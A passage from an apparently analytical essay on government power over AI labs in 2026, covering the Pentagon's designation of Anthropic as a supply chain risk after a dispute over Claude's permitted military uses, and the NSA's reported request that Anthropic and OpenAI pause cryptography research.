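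The dispute was about which tasks the military could give Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful purposes". When negotiations failed in February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut the company out of military contracts.

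The Pentagon used two laws, so two courts heard the case, and they reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the measures before her as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but barred it from ordering other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

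A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Eastman (2026) writes in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the court accepted that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

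Anthropic refused to sell Claude for the two uses, but it couldn't make the Pentagon accept the limits or keep it from turning to a competitor. The Pentagon's power to take away Anthropic's military business did not make the company give up its conditions. The outcome therefore depended largely on whether the Pentagon could manage without Claude.

The Pentagon could replace Claude, though not immediately. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products about eight months after the designation. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in several systems. By 10 September, Michael said that the move was about 90 per cent complete and that Maven had changed models months earlier. According to Sankar, the military now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

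It is less certain how well the replacements work. Sankar reported no effect on operations, and Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Both men had reason to call the change a success. One official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the software around the model. The Pentagon's general AI portal had no API access, did not let the official build agents and could not work inside an email inbox. If roughly right, this twelvefold difference supports the view that a model is much less useful without good access to a user's work, but it is little evidence of whether Claude is better than ChatGPT.

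Palantir kept its place in Maven when the underlying model changed, as the agenda-setting view predicts. Sankar said the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. But Palantir's customer made the decision to remove Claude, and Palantir didn't use its position to overrule anyone. The customer's leverage came from its budget, its legal powers and the existence of other good models. If Claude had been the only model that could do the work, Anthropic's refusal would have been much harder to get around.

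The dispute also shows the limit of a developer's conditions on use. Anthropic kept its model out of work it objected to, but the Pentagon did not change its position on lawful use. If another supplier accepts the uses Anthropic refused, the work will go ahead with that supplier's model instead.

### A request to stop asking about encryption

The American government has also tried to limit the questions that companies put to their own models. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared,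 among other things, that China would steal the work.

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause, but could not establish whether all the labs agreed. The NSA later objected to the reports and denied that it was holding AI back (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

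The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and justified the testing as a way to give defenders time.

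They cited Shafi Goldwasser in support, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner who had published her objection the day before. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully. But she distinguishes disclosing discoveries carefully from slowing down discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematics to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

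The argument is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one. If a competitor needs six months to find the same weakness, a pause that delays publication or theft by three months gives banks and governments three more months to replace their encryption. But a pause also delays the discovery of other weaknesses that an adversary may already know. Which effect is larger depends on how far ahead the American labs are, and outsiders can't judge their lead while the findings are secret.

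The NSA owned neither the models nor an app through which the researchers worked. Any influence it had came from the government's power over the labs. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A lab that expects the government to examine its next model has a reason to grant even a request without legal force. The NSA also belongs to the department that had just excluded Anthropic from military contracts. But the labs had approached the government themselves and may have shared its concern, so their caution doesn't prove that they gave in to pressure.

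The labs had leverage of their own because they knew things the government did not. They had chosen to test their models on cryptography, much as OpenAI had chosen which mathematics problems to attempt, and officials depended on them to report the results. The NSA needed their cooperation, but its own codebreakers could assess the findings, so the labs could not shape the agency's views as easily as an adviser can shape a busy minister's.

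For several months, the labs and the government also kept the matter from the public. Bachrach and Baratz would call part of this a nondecision, since people who rely on encryption could not debate a risk they had not heard of. Secrecy was reasonable because an early warning might have helped attackers. But it also let the labs help decide when the subject reached the public agenda, which they could do because their unreleased models had found the weaknesses.

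Ordinary users may notice the result in what they can ask AI models to do. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Apps that rely on these models will have the same restriction.
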